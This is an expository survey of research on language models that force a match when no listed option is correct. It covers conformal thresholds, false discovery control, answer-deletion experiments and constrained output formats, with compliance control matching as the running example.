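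The limit holds even for a useless score. If the scores were random numbers, the rule would reject about 95% of all items, whether or not they had a good match. The analyst therefore has to measure the false no-match rate as well. Rejecting a match also doesn't prove there is a gap in the list, since the evidence for the match may be weak.

She can limit the false no-match rate in the same way, with 99 items that do have a match. The check reports "no match" only if at most four of those 99 have a top score no higher than the new item's. An item that meets only one of the two conditions gets the corresponding verdict, and an item that meets both or neither goes to a person. Each error rate is then at most 5% on average, although the model could still choose the wrong entry for an item that has a match.

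The words "on average" matter here because the analyst has only one calibration set. If its absent items happened to score unusually low, her threshold will be too lenient for every later item. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual error rate for a given threshold, which shows how much a larger calibration set helps. All three rules below have a 5% limit:

| Absent items in the calibration set | How many may score as high as an accepted match | False match rate that 1 calibration set in 20 will exceed |
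|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 15% |
| 99 | 4 | 9% |
| 999 | 49 | 6% |

With fewer than 19 absent items, no match can pass, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment makes matches harder to accept. With 1,000 calibration items, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

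### Limiting the share of reported matches that are spurious

Even with a low false match rate, most reported matches can be false if few items have a real match. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have a match. A 5% false match rate among the other 970 would produce about 48 false matches, so even if the model found all 30 real ones, more than 60% of the reported matches would be false. Someone who has to follow up each match will care more about this share, called the false discovery rate, than about the false match rate.

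A containment guarantee doesn't limit this share either. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, showed this with a collection of molecules, 3% of which were active against HIV. They constructed conformal sets with 90% containment and selected the molecules whose set contained only "active". About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. Even with 99% containment, more than 35% were. Most of the sets contained both "active" and "inactive", so they were always right but gave no information, and the permitted errors were concentrated in the few sets with a single label.

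Their alternative, conformal selection, limits the expected false discovery rate directly. The calibration set is now a random sample of all items, present and absent. With the type of score they recommend for yes-or-no outcomes, the p-value is still (1 + the number of absent items that scored at least as high) / (*n* + 1), but *n* now includes the present items. If an analyst accepts every item with a p-value of at most *t*, she should expect no more than *t* false matches per item checked.

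The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, then chooses the threshold. For 200 requirements and a 10% limit, it finds the largest *t* for which 200 × *t* is at most 10% of the number of accepted matches. Suppose 150 requirements have a p-value of 0.07 or less. The expected number of false matches is then at most 200 × 0.07 = 14, within the limit of 15. If raising *t* to 0.08 adds only five matches, this upper bound rises to 16 but the limit rises only to 15.5, so the threshold has to stay below 0.08. The threshold depends on the whole batch and becomes more lenient when many items have strong evidence.

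All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration set, so they tend to be too low or too high together. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates identify this as the main difficulty in testing many items in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works for their p-values, but some other common methods don't. For example, Fisher's method, which combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, has a 20.5% error rate instead of the nominal 5% when there are three new items for every calibration item.

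The analyst also has to decide what counts as a false match. If the calibration data only record whether each item has a match, the limit covers cases where the model names an entry for an item that has none. The limit also covers cases where the model picks the wrong entry if the data record whether the entry it named is correct.

Conformal selection is less suitable for finding hidden gaps. In the example of 200 requirements, the model named a control for 154 of the 160 requirements that had one. With a 10% limit on the share of false matches, it could also name a control for 17 of the 40 requirements that had none, because 17 is just under 10% of 171. The false match rate would then be about 43%. Jin and Candès note that the method can also run in the opposite direction, which would limit the share of reported gaps that are false. This would save reviewers' time but wouldn't limit the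 number of gaps the report omits.

### When the right label has never appeared

In some tasks, the possible labels come from past data, and new ones keep appearing. A standard conformal set can contain only labels from that data, so it misses the right label whenever that label is new. Xie and colleagues give an example in which half of all new items have an unseen label. The set can then contain the right label with probability at most 0.5, although the nominal rate is 0.9.

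Their method uses an idea from the Good–Turing estimator, a classical formula for the chance that the next animal a biologist finds will belong to a new species. If many labels have appeared only once, new ones are probably still common. Let *M*1 be the number of labels that appear exactly once among *n* items. The p-value for the hypothesis that the next label is new is

(*M*1 + 1) / (*n* + 1).

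Suppose a database has 999 records and 49 customers appear in it exactly once. If the next record belongs to a new customer, 50 customers will appear exactly once among 1,000 records. Under exchangeability, each record is equally likely to be the last, so the chance that the last record belongs to one of those 50 customers is 5%, which gives a p-value of 0.05.

A user who allows a 10% error rate could assign 5 percentage points to the possibility of a new customer and 5 to errors among existing ones. The method could then leave the "joker" for unseen labels out of its sets and still keep its guarantee. If 199 customers appeared only once, the p-value would be 0.20, and the sets would have to include the joker unless the record itself provided evidence against a new customer.

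A more precise version of the test uses such evidence by counting only the single-appearance records that resemble familiar customers' records at least as closely as the new record does. If nine of the 49 do, the p-value falls to (9 + 1)/1,000, or 0.01. Given strong evidence that the label is new, the method can also return the joker alone.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with a target of 80% containment. Standard sets missed it when the reference sample was small and many faces were new, while the new method met it at every sample size. But the best-performing version uses the data to decide how to divide the error budget, and the strict guarantee covers only a division fixed in advance.

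"This label has never appeared" is a different claim from "no entry fits". Suppose a company has 247 controls, and the calibration sample contains requirements that match 180 of them. A new requirement that matches one of the other 67 has an unseen label, so the joker is correct even though a suitable control exists. If the sample also includes 200 requirements labelled "none", then "none" is a label already seen, and the joker isn't needed to report another gap. The two claims coincide when the candidate list is exactly the set of labels seen so far, as in a customer database built from past records. For a fixed catalogue of controls, calibrating on absent items more directly addresses whether any control fits.

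### Average rates and changing conditions

None of these guarantees applies to an individual item. Suppose 80% of absent items have no close distractor on the list, and the model wrongly matches 1% of them. The other 20% have a close distractor, and the model wrongly matches 21% of those. The average false match rate is 5%, but a reviewer checking an item with a close distractor should expect a rate of 21%. Xie and colleagues note that a guarantee for each kind of input is impossible without stronger assumptions or unlimited data. An analyst can calibrate separately on a few important groups, but each group then needs its own supply of absent items.

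The absent items used for calibration also have to resemble real ones. Pairing a company's controls with requirements from an unrelated field is an easy way to create them, but even the best-matching controls will then score low, and the threshold will be too lenient for real gaps where some controls nearly match. Planting realistic absent items in the live check avoids some of this mismatch. A new calibration is also needed after someone updates the model, rewrites the prompt or adds entries to the list, because any of these changes can alter the scores.

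*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method for data that keep changing. After each answer, a user indicates only whether it was right, and the system adjusts its threshold. This feedback also reveals what would have happened at every other threshold that would have released the same answer, so the system learns faster. The paper proves that the number of errors above the limit grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions. In matching, though, the method would depend on someone checking the reported matches, and forced fits often go uncorrected because nobody checks them.

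Conditions can change even when the items and the list stay the same, for instance when several agents work together. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) reports that containment fell from 90% to 74% when models saw their peers agree on a wrong answer.

### The cost in unanswered items

A strict limit on the error rate can leave a large share of questions unanswered. Dong and Shinnou (2026) measured this share for seven open models in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Their method estimates the error rate among the answers that each possible threshold would release, adds a margin for chance, and chooses the threshold that releases the most answers within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the limit cannot be met.

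On TriviaQA, the models gave wrong answers to between 8.8% and 16.9% of questions when they answered everything. With a 5% error limit and the tighter of two safety margins, they answered between 24% and 72% of questions, averaged over the runs that produced a valid threshold. The small model Qwen2.5-3B had no valid threshold in 34 of 100 random splits of the data, and Vicuna-7B had none in 99. With a 10% limit, every run produced a valid threshold, and the models answered between 52% and nearly 100% of questions.

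Even when a run finds a valid threshold, its error rate may exceed the limit. On CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B found a valid threshold in only 14 of 100 runs. In those runs it answered about 4% of the questions, and its error rate still averaged 5.5%. The guarantee limits how often the method releases a bad threshold across all runs, including those that find none, so the few that succeed may just have had lucky calibration data. The experiments also used a less strict correction for trying many thresholds than the paper's main theorem does.

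Even the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-14B, started with an error rate of 8.8% and had to withhold 38% of its answers to meet the 5% limit. If a matching check withheld answers at the same rate, a person would have to review 76 of 200 requirements.

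## Experiments that remove the right answer from the list

A statistical threshold can limit forced fits but doesn't explain why they happen. To look for causes, researchers delete the right answer from a multiple-choice question and ask the model again. The question and the wrong options stay the same, so a change in the model's behaviour must come from the deletion or from whatever replaced the answer.

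Versions of this experiment differ in how easily the model can reject the list. Some researchers replace the right answer with "None of the above", so the model can reject the list by choosing a letter as usual. Others say in the instructions that the model may answer "none". In the strictest version, the model has to point out that the right answer is missing without any hint in the prompt that it could be.

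### When "none of the above" is the right answer

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, used MMLU, a collection of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects. After screening out unsuitable questions, they presented each remaining one in three versions: the original, one with "None of the above" in place of the right answer, and one with "None of the above" in place of a wrong answer. They tested 28 models released up to early 2025, so even the newest are now almost two years old.

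The average score was 73.8% on the original questions and 35.0% when "none" was correct. Strong models also did much worse, with DeepSeek-V3 falling from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 93.4% to 59.2%. Claude 3 Haiku scored 20.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it seems to have avoided "none".

When "none" replaced a wrong answer, the average score was 67.4%, so the presence of "none" explains little of the drop. It does seem to mislead models occasionally, since these questions had only three options besides "none" and should have been slightly easier than the originals.

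The drop was much smaller in mathematics, at 18% for college mathematics compared with 66.3% for business ethics. (The paper's abstract gives 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics.) Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can solve a mathematical problem first and then notice that its answer isn't listed. In business ethics, the model has to compare the options, and one of them will always look best.

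The wording of the "no match" option also affects how often models choose it correctly. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did so 32.3% of the time when the option read "None of the above" and 13.4% of the time when it read "Answer not found". For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 47.6% and 37.6%. Relabelling this option could therefore change the number of gaps a matching check finds.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller, more carefully checked test in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 medical exam questions, and a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

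| Model | Original questions | "None of the other answers" correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

Accuracy fell the least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. The sample is small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues see the drops as a sign that models rely on familiar answer patterns instead of reasoning, but a model could also reason correctly about the patient and still tend to avoid choosing "none".

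### When the prompt gives no hint

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models simple addition problems, each with two wrong options, and told them to respond only with A or B. A model passed if it said that neither option was right or gave the correct sum anyway. GPT-4o never passed, although it got every sum right when the correct answer was listed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 0.1% of the time. When also told that the answer might not be among the options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 99% of the time, but GPT-4o still passed less than 1%.

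The researchers then replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose a noun every time. Both models can add, so they probably chose a noun because they were following the instruction to pick A or B, not because they thought it was the correct sum. Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen2-Math-7B refused to choose every time.

A model that accepts wrong sums can still reject a list for other reasons. In a separate test of 50 questions where every option was unsafe or blatantly wrong, GPT-4o refused to choose 88% of the time without any hint. One question was about how to use bleach, and one option was to mix it with ammonia. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which may be why GPT-4o rejected these options but not the wrong sums.

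Góral and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with post-trained versions, which were trained further to follow instructions and give replies people prefer. Without a hint, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the time and the post-trained version 16%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 41% and 0%. DeepSeekMath-7B also fell, from 92% to 12%, after training on instructions, but it rose to 100% after further training on preferences.

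These comparisons suggest that post-training can teach a model to accept a bad list, but don't show that base models are better at recognizing one. The prompt required an answer of A or B, and a base model is less likely to follow such an instruction, so it can pass by ignoring the options and writing the correct sum. A matching check has to return its verdict in a fixed format, so a model that succeeds by ignoring the format would be of little use.

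Góral and colleagues suspect that models learn this habit from human feedback. They examined 50 examples from a public dataset used in post-training and found that more than 40% of the preferred replies were factually wrong. This shows that the data are poor, but not that training on them makes models choose from a list with no right answer.

Larger models usually did better. The base version of Qwen2.5 passed 41% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 80% with 14 billion. The post-trained Llama 3.1 models passed 0% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 60% with 70 billion and 42.5% with 405 billion. The prompt may explain the drop at 405 billion, because the same model averaged 80% across six phrasings of the instruction. Another exception was GPT-4o, which did worse than GPT-4o mini.

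In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from questions about video clips and tested models from 2024 and 2025. Without a hint, no model reported the missing answer more than 2.4% of the time. When "None of the above" was an option, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 60.6% of the questions in one collection, GPT-4o for 31.0%, and most of the open models for less than 30%.

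### Choosing the least incorrect option

A model can answer a multiple-choice question just by ranking the options and returning the top one. It will be right whenever the right answer ranks first, but if that answer is deleted, it will return the runner-up. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models do multiple-choice question answering (MCQA) this way, and tests the idea on GPT-4o and six other models from the same generation or earlier.

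Researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly in every possible order of the options, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. They turned each option into a separate statement and asked the model whether that statement was correct. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right answers but also 27% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. Both models had consistently chosen the right answer when the options were listed together, yet they often accepted a wrong one presented alone.

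In another test, the researchers took questions that a model had got wrong and asked it to select every option it considered correct. GPT-4o selected its earlier wrong choice about 91% of the time and the right answer about 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced the right answer with meaningless characters and allowed the reply "no answer", GPT-4o gave that reply for about 60% of the questions it had always answered correctly before.

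The results fit the hypothesis, but part of the effect could come from a general tendency to say yes. A model that agrees too readily would accept many wrong options even if it had a good idea of which answer was right. Asking about each entry separately therefore removes the comparison between entries but doesn't ensure that the model reliably rejects the wrong ones. Someone who builds a matching check this way still has to measure how often the model accepts entries that don't match.

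Another experiment also suggests that models earn part of their score by comparing options. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) merged the options from several questions about the same passage into one list, so that each question had more plausible wrong answers. On one reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The length of the list didn't cause these drops, because when the researchers filled a list of the same length with answers to unrelated questions, every model that read text scored at least as well as on the original multiple-choice questions. Weaker models had apparently got some answers right because the original wrong options were easy to eliminate.

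The video models assigned almost no probability to "None of the above". Their confidence in the wrong option they chose was nearly as high as their usual confidence when the right answer was listed. A threshold on confidence would therefore catch few of these errors. The models were worse at detecting a missing answer in questions about the order of events, where the wrong options resembled the deleted answer more closely.

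The odds that a video model would choose "none" were 2.7 to 5.5 times as high for questions it had answered correctly before the right answer was removed, but it still chose a wrong option for most of them. Giving the models more frames from each video improved their accuracy on ordinary questions but made them less likely to report that the right answer was missing. A better model, or one with more information, may therefore find the right entry more often without getting better at reporting that there is none.

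### Results from newer models

Kim and Jung told models to abstain if no listed option was valid. Their main test included two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5. When the right option was removed, GPT-5 chose a wrong option for 11.6% of the mathematics questions and Claude Sonnet 5 for 20.7%. With the right option present, they had answered 98.3% and 96.7% correctly. On questions that each model had answered correctly in every run, the error rates were still 10.2% and 19.4%, so lack of knowledge explains few of these errors.

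Raising the stated penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points made almost no difference in the six models on which Kim and Jung tested it. GPT-5-mini, for example, chose a wrong option about 13% of the time at every penalty.

Error rates were much higher outside mathematics. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 14.4% of the mathematics questions but for 46.5% of 340 questions from many subjects. The subject may not be the only reason, because the mathematics questions had nine options left after the deletion and the others had three. The difference is in the same direction as the one Tam and colleagues found, and matching a legal requirement to a control is more like business ethics than arithmetic.

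Eltahir and colleagues' test is closer to real matching because several items share one candidate list. The researchers merged the 20 options from five questions about a passage into one list and deleted two of the five right answers. The model had to assign an option to each question or answer "none". In a second version, the model saw each question separately, with "none of these" among its options. The researchers measured errors on questions whose right answer was deleted and on those whose right answer remained, so their results give both a false match rate and a false no-match rate.

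| Model | Shared list: false match rate | Shared list: false no-match rate | Printed "none": false match rate | Printed "none": false no-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 14% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 5% | 24% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 3% | 44% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 2% | 55% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 0% | 52% | 11% |

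With the shared list, the models' ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of how often they make forced fits. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both answered about 75% of the remaining questions correctly, but their false match rates were 28% and 70%.

The subject of the questions also affects the newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. With a shared list, its false match rate was 17% on the reading test and 38% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

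These figures probably understate what the best current systems can do. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 are not their developers' most capable models. Eltahir and colleagues also turned reasoning off or kept it minimal, and Kim and Jung ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. More reasoning helped in several other experiments, though it didn't eliminate the errors.

### More "none" answers or better ones

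A model can correctly report more missing answers just by saying "none" more often, including when the right answer is on the list. Many deletion experiments can't detect this. Bedi and colleagues, Kim and Jung, and the video researchers never offered "none" alongside a right answer, so their results show how often a model picks a wrong answer when the right one is missing, but not how often it would say "none" when the right one is listed.

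In the video study, telling Qwen3-VL to check every option against the video step by step seemed to help. The model noticed that the right answer was missing 48.2% of the time, up from 17.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%, and its replies grew from about 8 tokens (words or parts of words) to more than 1,000. However, the ordinary questions had no "none" option, so the results don't show how often the instruction would make the model reject a list that contained the right answer.

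*Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a test that separates the two effects. The researchers asked eight models to classify photographs of plants, mostly by species, disease or pest damage. Every question offered up to four classes, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know". The right class was missing from 30% of the questions. In one version, the wrong options came from the same dataset, so a photograph of a diseased tomato leaf might appear with other tomato diseases as options. In the other, they came from different datasets and might include diseases of other crops.

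With plausible options, the models chose a wrong class for 32% to 60% of the questions that had no right answer. With implausible options, seven of the eight models said "none" more often. Gemma-4-31B, for example, correctly rejected 62% of the lists without a right answer, up from about 46%. But these models also said "none" more often when the right class was listed, and by a similar amount. They had become more willing to reject a list, but not much better at telling which lists to reject. Absent items from an unrelated field can make a statistical threshold too lenient, and these results show that they can also make a model look better at finding gaps than it is.

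The models hardly used the "I don't know" option for missing answers. It accounted for at most 8.4% of replies, and each model chose it about as often whether or not the right class was listed. When the researchers removed the option, Gemma-4-31B's correct "none" answers rose by 4.9 percentage points and its wrong "none" answers by 5.6 points. The model had apparently been using "I don't know" for uncertain cases, and many of these then became "none". A gap report from a system without an "I don't know" option may therefore contain some items that the model couldn't judge.

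Eltahir and colleagues found more encouraging results for printing "none" as an option. It lowered the false match rate of all eleven models they tested, but raised the false no-match rate of ten. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the two changes were about the same size. Gemini 3.8 Flash made fewer false matches while its false no-match rate stayed about the same, so a general tendency to answer "none" more often can't explain its improvement. However, the separate questions also had much shorter lists, so the printed option may not account for all of the improvement.

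A change that only trades one kind of error for another can still matter in practice. In the earlier example of 160 requirements with a control and 40 without one, Gemini 3.6 Flash's error rates with the shared list would produce a gap report with about 29 real gaps and 23 false ones. Its rates with the printed option would produce about 35 real gaps and 43 false ones. The second report is better if missing a gap is a serious problem and reviewers have time to check 78 entries.

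### People also choose from bad lists

Students find questions harder when "none of the above" is correct. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. The models' average fell by about twice as many percentage points, but the students and the models answered different questions. Education researchers also worry that a student can get credit for "none" by ruling out every listed option without knowing the right answer. A model's correct "no match" is limited as evidence of understanding for the same reason.

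Eyewitnesses make a similar mistake. Tam and colleagues cite a 1993 article by the psychologist Gary Wells, who found that witnesses tend to pick someone from a police line-up even when the culprit isn't there.

In *When All Options Are Wrong*, an early version of the research on additions, Góral and Wiśnios (2024) gave 50 people a quiz with 27 ordinary sums and three with no right answer among the options. People typed their replies, so they could object. They got 26.5 of the ordinary sums right on average, but 14 of the 50 didn't object to any of the three faulty questions. The paper also gives an average of 2.02 faulty questions spotted per person, which conflicts with its other figures. If 14 people spotted none and 15 missed exactly one, the average can't be above 1.86.

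People who could add also accepted wrong sums, which suggests that the format of a question can encourage forced fits. Models may force fits for a different reason, but these results still matter for human review, because a reviewer who receives a model's proposed match and a few alternatives is also choosing from a list.

### Problems with deleting the right answer

Deleting the answer marked correct can leave another acceptable answer on the list. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer marked correct is "a fetus", but if that is removed, "an embryo" is a reasonable reply among the remaining options. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions, but they mostly relied on GPT-4o to identify them, and it agreed with human judgement on only 72.4% of a sample of 200.

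Kim and Jung measured how much this problem can distort the results. One of their mathematics questions asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and the options include 15:60 as well as the official answer, 1:04. They excluded 119 of 1,237 mathematics questions, 72 because another option could be right and 47 because the official answer looked wrong. GPT-5's rate of choosing a wrong option then fell from 17.5% to 11.6%, so roughly 40% of its apparent errors came from the excluded 10% of questions. In the medical test, the clinician didn't confirm "none" for 32 of the 100 questions. Studies without such checks probably overstate how often models make forced fits.

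Deletion experiments also can't show whether a model distinguishes a partial match from no match, because they mark every remaining option as wrong.

Exam questions may also trigger habits that other tasks don't. Only 352 of the 14,042 MMLU questions originally included "none of the above" as an option, so a model that has learned from exams may be inclined to pick one of the other options even when none is right. It might be less inclined to do so when auditing a list of controls. Exam writers also design wrong options to tempt people who are unsure, whereas a company's list will contain many controls that are obviously irrelevant to a given requirement and perhaps one or two that come close. Error rates from exams could therefore be too high or too low for another task. Training can also change the habit, as Tam and colleagues found when they trained a small model on questions of this kind.

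The method is easier to transfer than the error rates. A company can take requirements whose matching control it already knows, confirm that no other control satisfies them, remove the matching control from the list and run its usual check again. This gives the false match rate. Running the same requirements with the complete list also gives the false no-match rate, as long as "no match" is an allowed answer both times.

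## Experiments on output formats that force a choice

In most of the deletion experiments, models could reject the listed options by choosing "none" or writing a different reply. Software that reads a model's output often allows neither. For example, if a compliance program accepts only the name of a control, a model that finds no suitable control still has to name one.

### How a format can rule out "no match"

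Developers can make "no match" impossible in several ways:

- A field may accept only a fixed set of values, such as the names of a company's controls.
- A field may be compulsory, so the model can't leave it blank.
- The developer may require the model to call a tool, so it can't reply that no tool would help.
- The output may consist of probabilities for the listed options, which have to add up to 1.

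None of this matters if the list always contains a match, or if one of the permitted values means "no match".

Software can use constrained decoding to limit a language model's output to a fixed set of values. The model writes one token at a time, and before each token the software blocks every continuation that would break the format. If the model would have written "none" but the format doesn't permit it, the model writes a permitted value instead. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier research showing that this blocking can distort a model's probabilities, and evidence that models do worse on some tasks when they must answer without writing intermediate steps.

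OpenAI lets developers control the format of its models' replies with a schema, which lists the fields and the values each may take. Every field must be compulsory. OpenAI warns in its documentation, *Structured Outputs*, that sticking to the schema "can result in hallucinations if the input is completely unrelated to the schema". It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. That instruction can work only if the schema permits an empty value or free text. A field that accepts only control names permits neither, so the developer also has to add "none" to the permitted values or allow the field to be null, the code for an empty value. The format's built-in way for the model to refuse a request is meant for safety refusals.

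A developer describes the problem in *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The developer had told GPT-5.2 to extract invoice data and keep the default values if it found nothing meaningful. Given an empty input on OpenAI's test page, the model returned an invoice with invented details. The developer couldn't reproduce this when calling the model directly, so it is only an anecdote. Another user recommended giving the model two formats to choose from, one for an invoice and one for "insufficient info", so it could decide whether it had enough information before filling in fields.

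Lifting the restriction may not be enough, because models tend to keep to the list when told to. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) told two open models to reply only with the code of an option and measured the probability of each possible next token. The valid codes typically received at least 99.7% of the total probability. Most of these questions had a right answer on the list, so the result doesn't show what the models would do if no option were right. But it is consistent with the addition experiments, in which several models obeyed an instruction to answer A or B when both were wrong.

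### Decision models on lists with no correct choice

Decision models can answer only from a fixed set of options. As Tang and Zheng describe them, they take a text and a question with its options, and return a probability for each option without writing anything. TypeSafe AI released the first commercial decision model, Jev, in September 2026. Decision models are attractive for matching because they are fast and cheap. Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests for less than $10.

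In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) defines each option's probability as the model's probability that it is right, given that the answer is on the list. A probability of 0.9 for a control therefore means that the control is probably right if any option is. TypeSafe recommends adding an option such as "none of the above" when the list might not contain the answer.

Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested what happens with and without that option. The study compared Jev with Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions on three datasets:

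- In MetaTool, the model reads a user's request and selects the software tools needed to fulfil it.
- In HotpotQA, it reads a question and selects the passages that support the answer. Each question needs two passages, and most come with eight others.
- In ECtHR, it reads the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and selects which of ten articles of the human rights convention were violated.

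Some of Munot's lists with no correct choice contained random tools or passages from other examples. Others contained only the wrong choices that came with the example, which are usually closer to the subject. For the human rights cases, Munot used the 153 in which none of the ten articles was violated. Munot tested the models on lists with and without "none of the above". In the table, confidence is the probability of the top choice, averaged over all the lists a model answered.

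| Choices on the list, all wrong | Confidence without "none": Jev | d1 | Luna | Chose "none" when offered: Jev | d1 | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random passages | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The request's own tools | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| The question's own passages | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 84% | 88% | 79% |
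| Human rights articles | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 37% | 7% | 17% |

Without a "none" option, the models were about as confident in a random tool as in one that came with the request, so their confidence was a poor guide to how badly the list fitted. Adding the option solved the problem almost completely for random choices and mostly for close passages, but it did little for the human rights cases.

The human rights cases are probably harder because each one reached the court after someone alleged a violation, so at least one article is likely to be relevant. To answer "none", the model has to judge that the facts don't amount to a violation, which is a legal question. Compliance checks raise the same difficulty when a control deals with the right subject but doesn't satisfy the requirement.

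Munot doesn't report how often the models chose "none" when a correct choice was listed. In a separate test, each list had one correct tool and ended with "None", and the models chose the correct tool 67% to 80% of the time. They therefore wrongly chose "None" at most 33% of the time, and possibly much less often, since some of the errors may have been wrong tools.

Luna can also refuse a question, returning no probabilities and giving no reason. It refused 46% of the lists of random choices, compared with about 5% of the lists made up of copies of a correct choice. The 46% includes lists with a "none" option, so the rate without one may have been higher. Munot sent one refused request again with small changes, and Luna answered when the list included either a suitable passage or "none of the above". Some refusals may therefore mean that nothing on the list fits, and a program that treats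 them as technical faults would lose that information. But refusals are a poor substitute for a "none" option, because Luna answered more than half of the random lists.

### Why thresholds and yes/no questions missed the right set

An item can have several correct entries, as when a requirement needs two controls. OpenAI and TypeSafe suggest thresholds on the probabilities, and an example in TypeSafe's documentation selects every option with a probability of at least 0.25. A threshold might also seem able to detect a missing match, since no option would pass it.

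Munot tested thresholds on examples with two or more correct choices. An example counted as a success only if every correct choice passed the threshold and every wrong one failed. Even the best threshold for each model and dataset, chosen using the test answers, succeeded on only 34% to 64% of examples.

The main reason is that the models divide the probability unevenly between correct choices. One question asks which of two tennis players is older, and their birth dates are in separate passages. All three models gave one passage more than 0.90 and the other less than 0.10. The split could be uneven even when the choices were identical. Munot supplied five copies of a correct choice, which should have received 0.20 each, and the highest and lowest differed by 17 to 79 percentage points on average. Luna and d1 usually favoured whichever copy came first.

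The best thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08, because some correct choices had small probabilities. With a threshold that low, the result for a list of ten can never be "no match", because if ten probabilities add up to 1, at least one must be 0.10 or more. The second most probable correct choice received only 0.11 to 0.19 on average, while the top choice on lists with no correct answer received 0.49 to 0.87. Raising the threshold enough to reject most of the wrong top choices would therefore also reject most of the second correct ones.

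Separate yes/no questions avoid this competition between options. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports that TypeSafe itself describes Jev's choice questions as relative to the options and its yes/no questions as absolute. In Munot's test, though, asking about each choice separately gave worse results in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The best thresholds succeeded on 24% to 54% of examples and ranged from 0.05 to 0.63, so a user couldn't simply treat anything above 0.5 as a yes.

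Part of the problem is that the models were worse at ranking the choices when they couldn't compare them. The wording of the question may also matter. The models gave a probability of at most 0.14 when asked whether the less favoured tennis passage "supports the answer", but 0.52 to 0.96 when asked whether it has information that answers part of the question. These questions mean different things, and the passage contains only half of what is needed. Someone checking controls would likewise have to decide whether to ask if a control satisfies all of a requirement or only part of it.

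All the examples in this comparison had at least two correct choices, so it doesn't show how well yes/no questions detect a list with no correct choice. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) tested this with Jev on 100 sums such as 674 + 27 − 60, each with three possible answers and a "None" option. Jev chose the right answer 99% of the time when it was listed, but chose "None" only 7% of the time when it wasn't. When asked a yes/no question about each answer instead, Jev correctly rejected all three 99% of the time.

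Jev apparently had difficulty with the calculation. When the researchers gave it the result, it chose "None" every time the correct answer was missing from the list. In a related test, its rate of correct "None" answers rose from 20% to 88% as the wrong answers moved further from the right one. Jev may estimate the result and pick the nearest number, though the researchers couldn't look inside the model to check. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that reasons in text before answering, got every sum right, whether or not the correct answer was on the list.

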